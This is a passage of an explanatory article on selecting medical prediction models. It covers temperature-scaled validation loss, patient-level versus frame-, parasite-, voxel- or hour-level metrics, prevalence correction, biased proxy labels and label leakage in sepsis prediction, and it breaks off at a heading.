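Confidence is the spread of the model's logits within each group of patients. Doubling all the weights doubles it. Expertise depends only on the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another, and is highest when they match the ideal direction. At a 50% threshold, the model misclassifies a share Φ(−expertise/2) of patients, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising expertise from 1.5 to 2 cuts that share from 23% to 16%.

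The refinement error depends only on expertise and falls as expertise rises. The calibration error is zero when confidence equals expertise and positive otherwise. Training does not force the two to be equal, but temperature scaling can make them equal. A model with an expertise of 2 and a confidence of 6 needs a temperature of 3, which removes its calibration error without changing its refinement error.

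Training tends to make a model overconfident because, once the model has fitted its training examples, it can still lower its log loss by becoming more confident. If a network assigns a probability of 90% to the correct outcome for every training patient, its training loss is 0.105. Tripling the logits reduces this to 0.001, although the network has learned nothing new. In the worked case, the same change doubled the loss on validation patients, some of whom the network got wrong. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) observed this growth in confidence in *Post-Hoc Reversal*. They trained image classifiers on photographs, about 40% of which people had mislabeled, and the temperature needed to correct the networks' confidence rose as training went on.

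Theoretical results for a simpler model are consistent with this. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues studied logistic regression with more parameters than the data can determine in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025). If training never stops, the direction of the weights settles while their size grows without limit, and the expected log loss on new cases becomes infinite, which early stopping avoids.

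The epoch with the lowest validation loss is usually a compromise between the two errors. Suppose the calibration error is lowest at epoch 20 and the refinement error at epoch 60. Their sum may be lowest at epoch 30, where the calibration error is rising as fast as the refinement error is falling. Berta and colleagues plot this pattern for an image network, which they trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to make the effect more visible.

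Refinement error can also reach its minimum before calibration error. Berta and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on large weights in logistic regression instead of the number of epochs. As they relaxed the penalty, calibration error usually reached its minimum first when most features were about equally informative, but refinement error usually did when a few informative features were mixed with many poor ones. They suggest that genomics and histopathology may resemble the second case, where training past the loss minimum would make discrimination worse. Selecting by refinement error and then recalibrating always gave a lower loss in this analysis, by 2% in one example and by up to 25% where the two minima were far apart.

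A rising validation loss does not prove that the ranking is still improving. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020) describes networks trained on subsets of a large photograph collection. Their held-out loss rose steeply while their error rate stayed flat, and after recalibration the loss was stable too. In *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023), rising calibration error increased the loss while refinement error stayed fairly flat, so later checkpoints were no better at discrimination. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and accuracy then fell from 74.77% at epoch 6 to 73.60% at epoch 9, so it was better to stop near the loss minimum.

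### Selecting by the loss after rescaling

Berta and colleagues propose a rule that separates the two errors. It has five steps:

1. Train for the full planned number of epochs and save a checkpoint after each.
2. For each checkpoint, find the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the validation set.
3. Record that lowest loss, which estimates the refinement error.
4. Keep the checkpoint for which the recorded loss is lowest.
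5. Recalibrate that checkpoint, for example with the temperature already found.

The extra computation is small, because each fit is a search for one number. Fitting and scoring the temperature on the same validation patients makes the estimate slightly optimistic, but a version with five-fold cross-validation, which takes more computation, did no better. The rule also works for choosing hyperparameters, and a developer can replace temperature scaling with another recalibration method. Ranjan and colleagues had already recommended tracking the temperature-scaled loss, although the gains they report also come from averaging the weights of several checkpoints or combining several networks.

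In their image experiments, Berta and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet ten times each on three datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains house numbers. They held out 10% of the training images for validation and trained for 300 epochs. The table compares average test results for checkpoints selected by raw validation loss and by the rescaled loss. They applied temperature scaling to the chosen checkpoint in both cases, so the differences come only from how they selected it.

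| Data | Network | Test log loss, raw → rescaled | Test accuracy, raw → rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 → 0.154 | 94.6% → 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 → 0.120 | 95.9% → 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 → 0.983 | 73.2% → 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 → 0.771 | 78.4% → 78.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 → 0.119 | 96.9% → 97.0% |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 0.109 → 0.109 | 97.3% → 97.3% |

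The loss fell by 2% to 4% on the two CIFAR datasets and hardly at all on SVHN. Selecting by the Brier score, which is less sensitive to extreme confidence, worked about as well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but not on CIFAR-100.

In the second set of experiments, the researchers trained XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 rows. They split each dataset five times into 64% training, 16% validation and 20% test data. For each split they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings and used the same criterion to choose both the setting and the stopping point. On most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, selecting by the rescaled loss gave a lower test loss than selecting by the raw loss. It also often gave better accuracy and AUC. On average, training stopped earliest with log loss and later with the rescaled loss.

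The results were noisy on smaller datasets, and the advantage became clear only at about 10,000 rows, or 1,600 validation cases. Many medical studies have far fewer. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can overfit small validation sets, and suggest cross-validation or more strongly constrained recalibration. Their main outcome, log loss after recalibration, was nearly the same quantity they used for selection, and they did not measure clinical outcomes such as sensitivity at a fixed specificity. Apicella and colleagues, whose comparison of selection criteria comes later, did not test criteria that account for calibration.

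### Rising loss in a small set of retinal images

*Learning from few examples* (Berk, Ozturan and colleagues, 2022) shows the divergence on a small dataset. The researchers trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. This has no direct clinical use, but it is a hard test of learning from little data. One of their datasets had 1,706 images from 853 patients, with 214 images for validation. Another had 3,098 images from 1,959 people.

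Validation cross-entropy rose for most of the epochs and then leveled off, while validation accuracy and AUC improved. By the end of training, most predicted probabilities for validation images were close to 0 or 1, and some of these confident predictions were wrong. To test whether these errors explained the rising loss, the researchers trained a network with the loss 1 + cos(πp), where p is the probability given to the true class. This loss is never more than 2, even for a confident error. Validation loss then fell during training, although the network still made confident errors. The unbounded penalty of cross-entropy therefore accounts for the rise, but it does not explain why the network became so confident.

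In their main text, the researchers report selecting checkpoints by validation accuracy, but in their parameter lists they give validation AUC as the criterion. On the smaller dataset, the five selected checkpoints came from epochs 37 to 109. All had a validation AUC of 0.81, but their test AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.69. On the larger dataset the gap was much smaller, with validation AUCs of 0.64 to 0.67 and test AUCs of 0.61 or 0.62. Ignoring the rising loss let the researchers keep later checkpoints, but the best AUC on 214 images poorly predicted performance on new patients. They did not report test results for the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss, so the study does not show how selecting by loss would have changed test performance.

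### Rescaling does not take account of the clinic's threshold

As with the halved risks in the first section, overconfidence doesn't harm a clinic that sets its cutoff from the ranked scores, but it can harm one that acts on the stated risk. In the worked case, a clinic with a 5% threshold would flag all 100 patients under the original model, for a net benefit of 0.474. After the tripling, half of the patients have a stated risk of 0.14%. The clinic would not flag them, so it would miss five people with the condition and its net benefit would fall to 0.447. Recalibrating the model recovers the lost net benefit.

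But the rescaled loss is still a log loss, so it reflects performance at all the thresholds that log loss includes. Models A and B need no recalibration, so Berta and colleagues' rule would still choose A, although the clinic that acts at a 10% risk needs B. A developer who knows that threshold can recalibrate each candidate and then compare their net benefit at 10%.

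## Models are scored on images or hours, but clinics judge patients

The examples so far gave each patient one predicted risk, but many medical models score smaller units, such as the frames of a video, the patches of a tissue slide, the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of a scan or the hours of a hospital stay. Machine learning papers often call these units objects or instances. Validation loss averages the errors over objects, while the clinic needs one result per patient and combines the object scores to get it. Most rules for combining them are not simple averages, so the model with the lowest loss per object may not give the best results per patient.

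### Combining seven frames into one result

Suppose a model examines seven frames from each patient and correctly labels 95% of the frames from unaffected patients as negative. If the clinic calls a patient positive whenever the model labels any frame positive, an unaffected patient gets the right result only if the model labels all seven frames correctly. If its errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so about 30% of unaffected patients get a false positive result.

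The clinic could require two positive frames instead. An unaffected patient then gets the right result if the model makes no error or exactly one:

0.95⁷ + 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ = 0.96

Patient specificity rises from 70% to 96%, while the model and its validation loss stay the same.

Vanwinckelen (2017), in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*, gives general formulas for the any-frame rule, again for independent errors. If the model has a specificity of s and a sensitivity of r on single frames, then

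Patient specificity = sⁿ

Patient sensitivity = 1 − sⁿ(1 − r)ᵐ

where n is the number of the patient's frames without signs of disease and m the number with them. A false positive on a healthy frame raises patient sensitivity, because it flags an affected patient for the wrong reason.

The next table applies both rules to two invented models. It assumes that all seven frames of an affected patient show the disease.

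| Model | Frame sensitivity | Frame specificity | Patient sensitivity and specificity, any frame | Patient sensitivity and specificity, two frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% | 95% | 99.8% and 70% | 98% and 96% |
| D | 40% | 99% | 97% and 93% | 84% and 99.8% |

Model C has a higher average of sensitivity and specificity on frames than model D (77.5% against 69.5%). But a clinic that requires 90% patient specificity and uses the any-frame rule has to take model D. If the clinic can switch to the two-frame rule, model C is the better choice. The developer therefore has to know the rule before choosing a model, or choose the rule and the model together.

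The right rule also depends on what share of the patient's material shows the disease. If only one frame in seven does, model C finds 71% of affected patients with the any-frame rule but only 17% with the two-frame rule. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey of methods that learn from labeled groups of objects, calls this share the witness rate. When it is very low, averaging over the objects also works badly, because the few positive ones hardly change the average. But the any-object rule becomes impractical when there are many objects. If each slide has hundreds of patches and a model mislabels 1% of the patches on every healthy slide, the rule labels every healthy slide as diseased.

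Vanwinckelen ranked learning algorithms by their performance on single objects and on groups of objects. The correlation between the two rankings was positive but well below one, for both AUC and accuracy. The survey likewise concludes that the best classifier of groups is rarely the best classifier of single objects. Both works mainly concern algorithms that learn from group labels, so they do not show how often the two rankings would differ for models trained on labeled frames.

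### Correlated errors

Frames from the same patient share a camera, a blood sample and an anatomy, so the model's errors on them are rarely independent. Every row of this table has a frame specificity of 95%, but the rows differ in how the errors are distributed across patients.

| How false positive frames occur | Patient specificity, any frame | Patient specificity, two frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in all patients | 70% | 96% |
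| Only in 10% of patients, where each frame has a 50% chance | 90% | 91% |
| On all seven frames in 5% of patients | 95% | 95% |

Correlation makes the any-frame rule perform much better than a calculation assuming independent errors suggests, because the errors are concentrated in fewer patients. It makes the two-frame rule perform slightly worse, because a second positive frame no longer adds much evidence. A developer cannot work out patient specificity from the average frame error, which is the same in every case. The only reliable way to measure it is to apply the clinic's rule to whole patients in the validation set.

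A hospital study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how strongly errors on the same patient can be correlated. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score every 15 minutes. At each site they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, specificity at that threshold was 83% per hospital encounter and 96% per prediction, where the outcome was sepsis within the next four hours. The median patient had 93 predictions. If errors were independent, a patient with 93 predictions would have had only a 2% chance of avoiding a false alert.

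At MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, specificity was 96% both per prediction and per encounter, and the median patient had only 11 predictions. The other site had the same specificity per prediction, but the model falsely flagged 17% of patients without sepsis there, compared with 4% at MetroHealth.

### Parasite counts and variation between patients

An average over objects also gives more weight to patients who have more of them. *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* (Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning, 2022) gives the example of four infected patients, one with 50,000 parasites per microliter of blood and three with 300 each. A model that finds every parasite in the first patient and none in the others has an object sensitivity of 98% and a patient sensitivity of 25%. The paper describes this as realistic because blood samples differ so much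 in appearance.

Malaria software commonly counts the objects that the model labels as parasites and calls the patient positive if the count per microliter reaches a threshold T. Some of those objects are false positives, and their number varies between patients. Let F be the number per microliter in a given patient, with mean μ and standard deviation σ across patients. If F follows a bell-shaped distribution, a specificity of 95% requires

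T = μ + 1.65σ

The hardest infected patient to detect is one with an unusually clean sample, which might contain only μ − 1.65σ false positives. Detected parasites have to make up the remaining 3.3σ. If the model finds a share S of the parasites on average, the lowest parasite density that it can reliably detect is

L = 3.3σ / S

This limit of detection should be about 100 parasites per microliter, judging by the World Health Organization's tests for microscopists. A model that finds 90% of parasites with a σ of 30 has a limit of 110 and fails, while one that finds 80% with a σ of 20 has a limit of 83 and passes. The mean μ drops out of the formula because the clinic can raise T to compensate for it, but no threshold removes the variation between patients. Pooling all patients' objects to calculate a false positive rate hides that variation. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning found the estimate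 slightly optimistic but useful for comparing algorithms during development.

Object-level AUC is especially misleading for malaria detection. At 100 parasites per microliter, there are about 50,000 uninfected red blood cells for each parasite, so a model with an AUC of 0.999 can still produce 50 false positives per parasite. A developer can also raise the AUC without helping patients by adding easy negative objects to the validation set.

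### The *Loa loa* coagulation experiment

*Beyond validation loss* directly compares selecting models by their performance on objects with selecting them by their performance on patients. Delahunt and colleagues were developing a device that detects *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm, from the movement of its larvae in fresh blood. Health workers would use it before distributing a drug against another worm disease, because the drug can cause severe reactions in people with heavy *Loa loa* infections. In field trials, the blood sometimes coagulated before imaging, which stopped the larvae from moving and could lead to a false negative. The researchers therefore needed a second model to recognize coagulated samples.

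The device records seven videos along the capillary tube that holds each patient's blood, and the researchers took one still frame from each video. Coagulated blood looks like a checkerboard, so they described each frame by its spatial frequencies. A support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, learned to score single frames as coagulated or not. Each patient got the score of the Nth video, presumably after the videos were ranked by score. If so, a patient was classified as positive only if at least N frames were. N was a hyperparameter, as were settings of the support vector machine and the feature selection.

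The researchers ran two automated searches for the best hyperparameters, using software that proposes new settings based on the results of earlier ones. The only difference was that one search maximized the AUC over frames and the other maximized the AUC over patients. The training loss of a support vector machine is hinge loss, not frame-level AUC, but the researchers report similar results when they calculated hinge loss.

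The best models from the two searches had very similar ROC curves for frames, but the one from the patient-driven search had a much better curve for patients. Across all the settings the software tried, frame-level and patient-level AUC were uncorrelated. Each search improved the AUC it targeted, while the other AUC showed no trend.

The experiment is good evidence that frame-level AUC was a poor guide for this model, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Delahunt and colleagues compared the winning settings on the same five validation folds used to select them, so some of the gain may come from choosing settings that scored well by chance. They show the AUCs only in graphs and do not state the number of patients. If there were few patients, chance variation in patient-level AUC would also weaken the correlation.

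N complicates the result further because frame-level AUC is the same for every N, so a search driven by it cannot tune N. If the software varied N along with the other settings, that variation caused part of the scatter in patient-level AUC. A fairer comparison would have used frame-level AUC to choose the support vector machine and then patient-level AUC to choose N. The paper does not report that comparison, so it does not show whether the patient-driven search found frame scores better suited to classifying patients or just a better N.

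Both searches trained the support vector machine on frames, which are more numerous and easier to classify than patients. The result therefore applies only to choosing between trained models.

### False alarms over a hospital stay

Early-warning systems combine hourly predictions instead of frames. If hourly specificity is 99% and errors are independent, a patient who stays 72 hours has a 52% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁷²). If false alarms cluster in some patients, as at Michigan, fewer patients have any, but those who do have more of them. The average is 0.72 false alarms per stay in both cases. A hospital needs the number of alarms to estimate staff workload, but it may need the number of patients with false alarms to estimate unnecessary treatment.

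Developers often reduce false alarms with a rule applied to the model's output. In *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, the system sounds an alarm only after a set number of warnings within a set number of hours. Other developers silence repeated alarms. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of silencing in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, using a neural network whose hyperparameters and stopping point they had chosen by validation loss. They trained it on US intensive care data and applied it to 40,132 German intensive care stays. At a threshold with 80% sensitivity, it produced 0.55 alarms per hour in patients without sepsis, or 13 per day. Silencing the system for four hours after each alarm reduced this to 0.14 per hour, which is still more than three per day.

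Scoring each patient once introduces its own errors when a model monitors patients continuously. The usual method takes each patient's highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied this method to the Epic sepsis model in 31,951 hospitalizations and obtained an AUC of 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for each true one. They then tested the model's score each hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC, averaged over the hours since admission, was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

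The patient-level figures were too favorable for two reasons. For patients with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignored earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had less time to produce a false alert. Do and colleagues found the opposite bias in their German data, where patients without sepsis had more hours of scores, which raised their maximum scores by chance. Matching the lengths of observation raised the network's AUC by 0.08.

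These choices can also change which model scores best. In most of Do and colleagues' comparisons, the neural network beat logistic regression. But logistic regression scored higher on the German data when they scored each patient only once, six hours before sepsis or the end of the record, without matching the lengths of observation. A developer could therefore choose the wrong model for hourly monitoring by using a patient-level score that does not resemble how the clinic will use the model.

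The evaluation must also account for silencing repeat alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues muted the system for eight hours after each alert, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that in patients who later developed sepsis, early false alerts triggered the mute and blocked useful alerts closer to onset.

Event-based measures count alarms and episodes of illness instead of hours. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) defines two such measures for a system that silences itself for 30 minutes after an alarm. Event recall is the share of episodes preceded by an alarm, and alarm precision is the share of alarms followed by an episode within eight hours. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) combines the two by measuring event recall at a fixed alarm precision, and adds the time between the first alarm and the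 event.

*SepsisLens* (2026) shows why either event recall or the false alarm rate has to be held fixed when comparing models. At thresholds chosen on validation data, three of the seven competing models had higher event recall than the SepsisLens system, but their false alarm rates were 1.8 to 2.1 times as high. At equal event recall, SepsisLens had the lowest false alarm rate. Selecting by event recall alone would have favored the models with the looser thresholds.

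Researchers who detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings use similar measures. *SzCORE* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, recommends reporting results by second and by seizure, along with false alarms per day. Specificity by second is not very informative because seizures are rare. A detector that raises one false 60-second alarm every hour has a specificity above 98%, yet it interrupts staff 24 times a day. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (2025) describes a later challenge that ranked algorithms by an F1 score calculated on seizures. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) uses the same kind of score for AI agents that analyze brain recordings.

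The seizure-level measures usually count any overlap between a predicted and a real seizure as a detection. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) points out that a model could therefore score well by predicting one continuous seizure. Such a model would be useless, but it would detect every real seizure and might produce only one false detection. A developer who selects models by event sensitivity and false detections per hour should also check second-by-second results or the total predicted seizure time.

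Rules that combine neighboring segments are common here as well. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) describes a detector for wearable devices that requires 8 positive segments out of 10. If errors were independent and specificity were 95% per segment, fewer than two in a billion seizure-free windows of ten segments would trigger the detector. The rule filters out isolated errors but does little against a disturbance that lasts through most of the window.

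### Voxels and lesions

Segmentation models mark the outline of a lesion by classifying each voxel of a scan. Developers usually evaluate them by the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted region A and the true region G:

Dice = 2|A ∩ G| / (|A| + |G|)

A large lesion contains more voxels than a small one, so it affects the score more. Suppose a patient has one lesion of 10,000 voxels and ten of 50 voxels each. Model E outlines the large lesion perfectly and misses the others. Model F finds all eleven lesions but marks only 9,000 voxels of the large one. Neither model marks any healthy tissue.

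| Model | Dice | Lesions found | Lesion-wise Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.98 | 1 of 11 (9%) | 0.09 |
| F | 0.95 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 0.995 |

A developer who selects by Dice would choose model E. Voxel-averaged cross-entropy also tends to favor model E, because the small lesions make up less than 5% of the diseased voxels. Model F is far better for a neurologist who follows multiple sclerosis by counting lesions, but the voxel score may be the right measure for a radiotherapist who needs the exact edge of a single large tumor.

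The last column uses a measure from BraTS 2023, a brain tumor segmentation competition. It is the sum of the Dice scores for each lesion, divided by the number of true lesions plus the number of falsely predicted ones. *Automated Detection of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions on 7-tesla MRI* (2026) uses it because voxel-level measures give too much weight to large lesions. *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* (2026) found that in real MS scans, the ordinary Dice score correlated only weakly with the lesion-wise score for small lesions, and more strongly for large ones.

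Other results confirm that models with nearly equal Dice scores can differ in the lesions they find. *Learning to Look Closer* (2025) compares two versions of a network on five collections of brain scans. The difference in Dice between the versions was usually no larger than the variation between cross-validation folds, but one version found more lesions in most of the collections. On the brain tumor scans, though, it also marked so many false lesions that its lesion-level F1 score was lower than the other version's. Lesion sensitivity should therefore be reported with a limit on false lesions, just as patient sensitivity should be reported with a specificity.

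The result also depends on what counts as finding a lesion. *Learning to Look Closer* accepts an overlap of one voxel, while *SegHeD+* (2024) requires at least 10% of the lesion's volume. A model that marks 4 voxels of a 50-voxel lesion has found it only by the first definition. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) reports sensitivity separately for lesions of up to 150 voxels, and model E's sensitivity for these would be 0%.

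Lesion counts still have to be converted into a result for each patient. *Divide-then-Diagnose* (2026), which uses videos from a swallowed camera capsule, reports both the share of patients in whom the model finds every clinically reported lesion and the share in whom it finds at least one. Among patients with three lesions, a model with an independent 80% chance of finding each lesion would find all three in 51% of patients and at least one in 99%. The first figure matters if the doctor will rely on the model for the full diagnosis, but the second may be enough if any finding leads the doctor to review the whole video.

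## When the validation data misrepresent the clinic

A developer can evaluate models per patient, at the clinic's threshold, and still choose the wrong one, because any metric depends on the validation data. The validation set may contain a larger share of ill patients than the clinic sees, or its labels may record something other than illness. The evaluation may count predictions as successes even though they came after doctors had already acted. Once doctors use the model, their decisions may also change the outcomes it predicts.

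### Correcting for a different prevalence

Flores and colleagues point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that developers deliberately train many medical models on more balanced data than the clinic will supply. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 90% when half the patients are ill, but only about 16% when 2% are.

The predicted risks are wrong for the same reason. By Bayes' rule, a calibrated risk p for a patient with features x satisfies

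p/(1 − p) = π₀/(1 − π₀) × LR(x)

where π₀ is the prevalence in the development data, and the likelihood ratio LR(x) says how many times more common those features are among ill patients than among healthy ones. If the clinic has a prevalence of π and the likelihood ratio is the same there, only the first factor changes. The patient's risk q in the clinic is therefore given by

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

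Lowering the prevalence from 50% to 2% divides the odds by 49. A predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9) becomes about 16% (odds of 9/49). A clinic that applied a 10% threshold to the uncorrected risks would flag patients whose real risk was as low as 0.2%.

To estimate a metric at the clinic's prevalence, the developer also has to reweight the validation patients. Each ill patient gets a weight of π/π₀ and each healthy patient a weight of (1 − π)/(1 − π₀). In this example the weights are 0.04 and 1.96. Reweighting leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUC unchanged, because all patients with the same label get the same weight. It does change log loss and net benefit, and can change which model is best. The next table compares two invented models that sort patients into only two groups, for a clinic that acts at a risk of 10%.

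| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit at 50% prevalence | Net benefit at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 95% | 90% | 0.469 | 0.008 |
| H | 90% | 97% | 0.448 | 0.015 |

Model G looks better on a balanced validation set. For every 1,000 patients in the clinic, it would find one more ill patient than model H but produce about 69 more false positives. At a 10% threshold, those false positives far outweigh the extra case, so model H is the better choice for the clinic.

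Both corrections assume that ill patients have the same features in the clinic as in the validation data, and that healthy patients do too. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable when the disease produces the features, as a tumor produces a shadow on a scan. The assumption is less suitable when the features affect whether the patient later falls ill.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) isolates the effect of prevalence in 30 medical image classification tasks. The development data were balanced, and the deployment data had class ratios from 1:1 to 10:1. The researchers changed the ratio by leaving out images from existing test sets, so the images within each class stayed comparable. Calibration error generally grew as the ratio moved away from balance.

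Clinics often differ from the validation data in more than prevalence. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 hospital encounters. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Of all the encounters, 68% were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and such patients are probably easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. A change in prevalence alone does not change the AUC, so reweighting the full data set by prevalence could not have revealed the lower AUC among admitted patients.

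### Labels that stand in for illness

Developers often train and validate a model on a proxy, an outcome that is easier to find in the records than the one that matters in the clinic. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted health care costs.

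The health system in the study automatically identified patients for enrollment if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The gap arose because unequal access to care led the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Across the sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses but cost only 12% more. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

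Validation loss could not have exposed the problem, because the developer would have computed it on costs too. Checking each group separately would not have helped either, because the models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. Even selecting a model by its performance on the worst-served subgroup, which a later section covers, fails if the label is biased against that subgroup.

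The same paper presents AEquity, a method for catching such labels early by comparing the possible labels before the developer chooses one. The researchers tested it on total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions, and report that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to find the least biased of the three. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks, since it reliably measures how much care people use. The developer has to judge whether use of care is a fair stand-in for need, because this can't be determined from statistics computed on costs.

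*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how a biased label also affects the choice of inputs. Suppose people who live far from a hospital have lower medical costs because they go there less often. Adding distance to the model could lower its validation loss on costs while making it worse at finding ill patients.

Among hospitals that reported how they used predictive models, 79% used them to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). Hospitals were less likely to evaluate these models than models for clinical care.

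Clinical labels can also be proxies. No single test establishes sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to the health record. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the same model at the same hospitals using three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 with the rules that the US government uses for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 with the research definition called Sepsis-3, and 0.85 with a definition for public health surveillance.

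Sepsis-3 also depends on what doctors did, since it counts an infection only if they ordered cultures and antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated. If a model flagged one of them, the evaluation would count the alert as a false positive, although a warning is most useful for this kind of patient.

The labeled onset time may also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that warns four hours before the labeled onset would look early in validation but would be three hours late by these clinicians' judgment.

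### Sepsis predictions before treatment

A warning is of little use if the doctor has already begun treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, including 3,766 with sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then calculated the model's performance three times, excluding more late predictions each time.

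| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The sepsis model did no better than chance before doctors acted. One likely reason is label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain information that comes from the diagnosis it is meant to predict. Version 1 of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. In Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist on the study, said the team suspected that some of the data reflected clinicians' belief that a patient might have sepsis.

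Leakage explains only part of the drop. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record by the first sign of treatment, against 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria, so the model had less information. Unequal observation times may also have lowered the AUC, as in the sepsis studies in the previous section. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score up to the cutoff, which gave patients without sepsis more time to reach a high score. Those patients stayed in the hospital for a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours.

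To separate these effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from the current stay. The Epic model had a slightly higher AUC on the usual evaluation, which used predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria (0.62 against 0.60). The simple model's AUC fell less when the evaluation used only predictions made before treatment, and was then slightly higher than the Epic model's (0.51 against 0.47). Neither model was useful before treatment, but a developer choosing between stronger models could face the same reversal in ranking.

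Version 1 also gave little warning at other hospitals. In two county emergency departments, its alerts came a median of 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

The results for version 2 are better. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first culture, antibiotic or lactate order, the AUC at the four health systems they studied fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 and stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. However, the model was sending alerts to staff during the study. An alert could have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 label, and so made the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because the rate of sepsis did not change and the hospitals had used version 1 alerts before.

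Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running version 2 without showing its scores to clinicians. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those before the first lactate order. The lactate restriction also raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the restricted group contained a larger share of patients with sepsis. The two AUCs may therefore come from different mixes of patients, so the drop is weaker evidence of leakage than it first appears.

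Another useful check is to measure the model's performance separately on patients whose illness doctors have not yet suspected. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* describes a model that identified 97.5% of sepsis cases in which staff began screening within 30 minutes of triage, but 76% of the others. The model's overall sensitivity of about 85% overstates how well it finds the patients who most need a warning.

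### Accurate predictions that lead to harm

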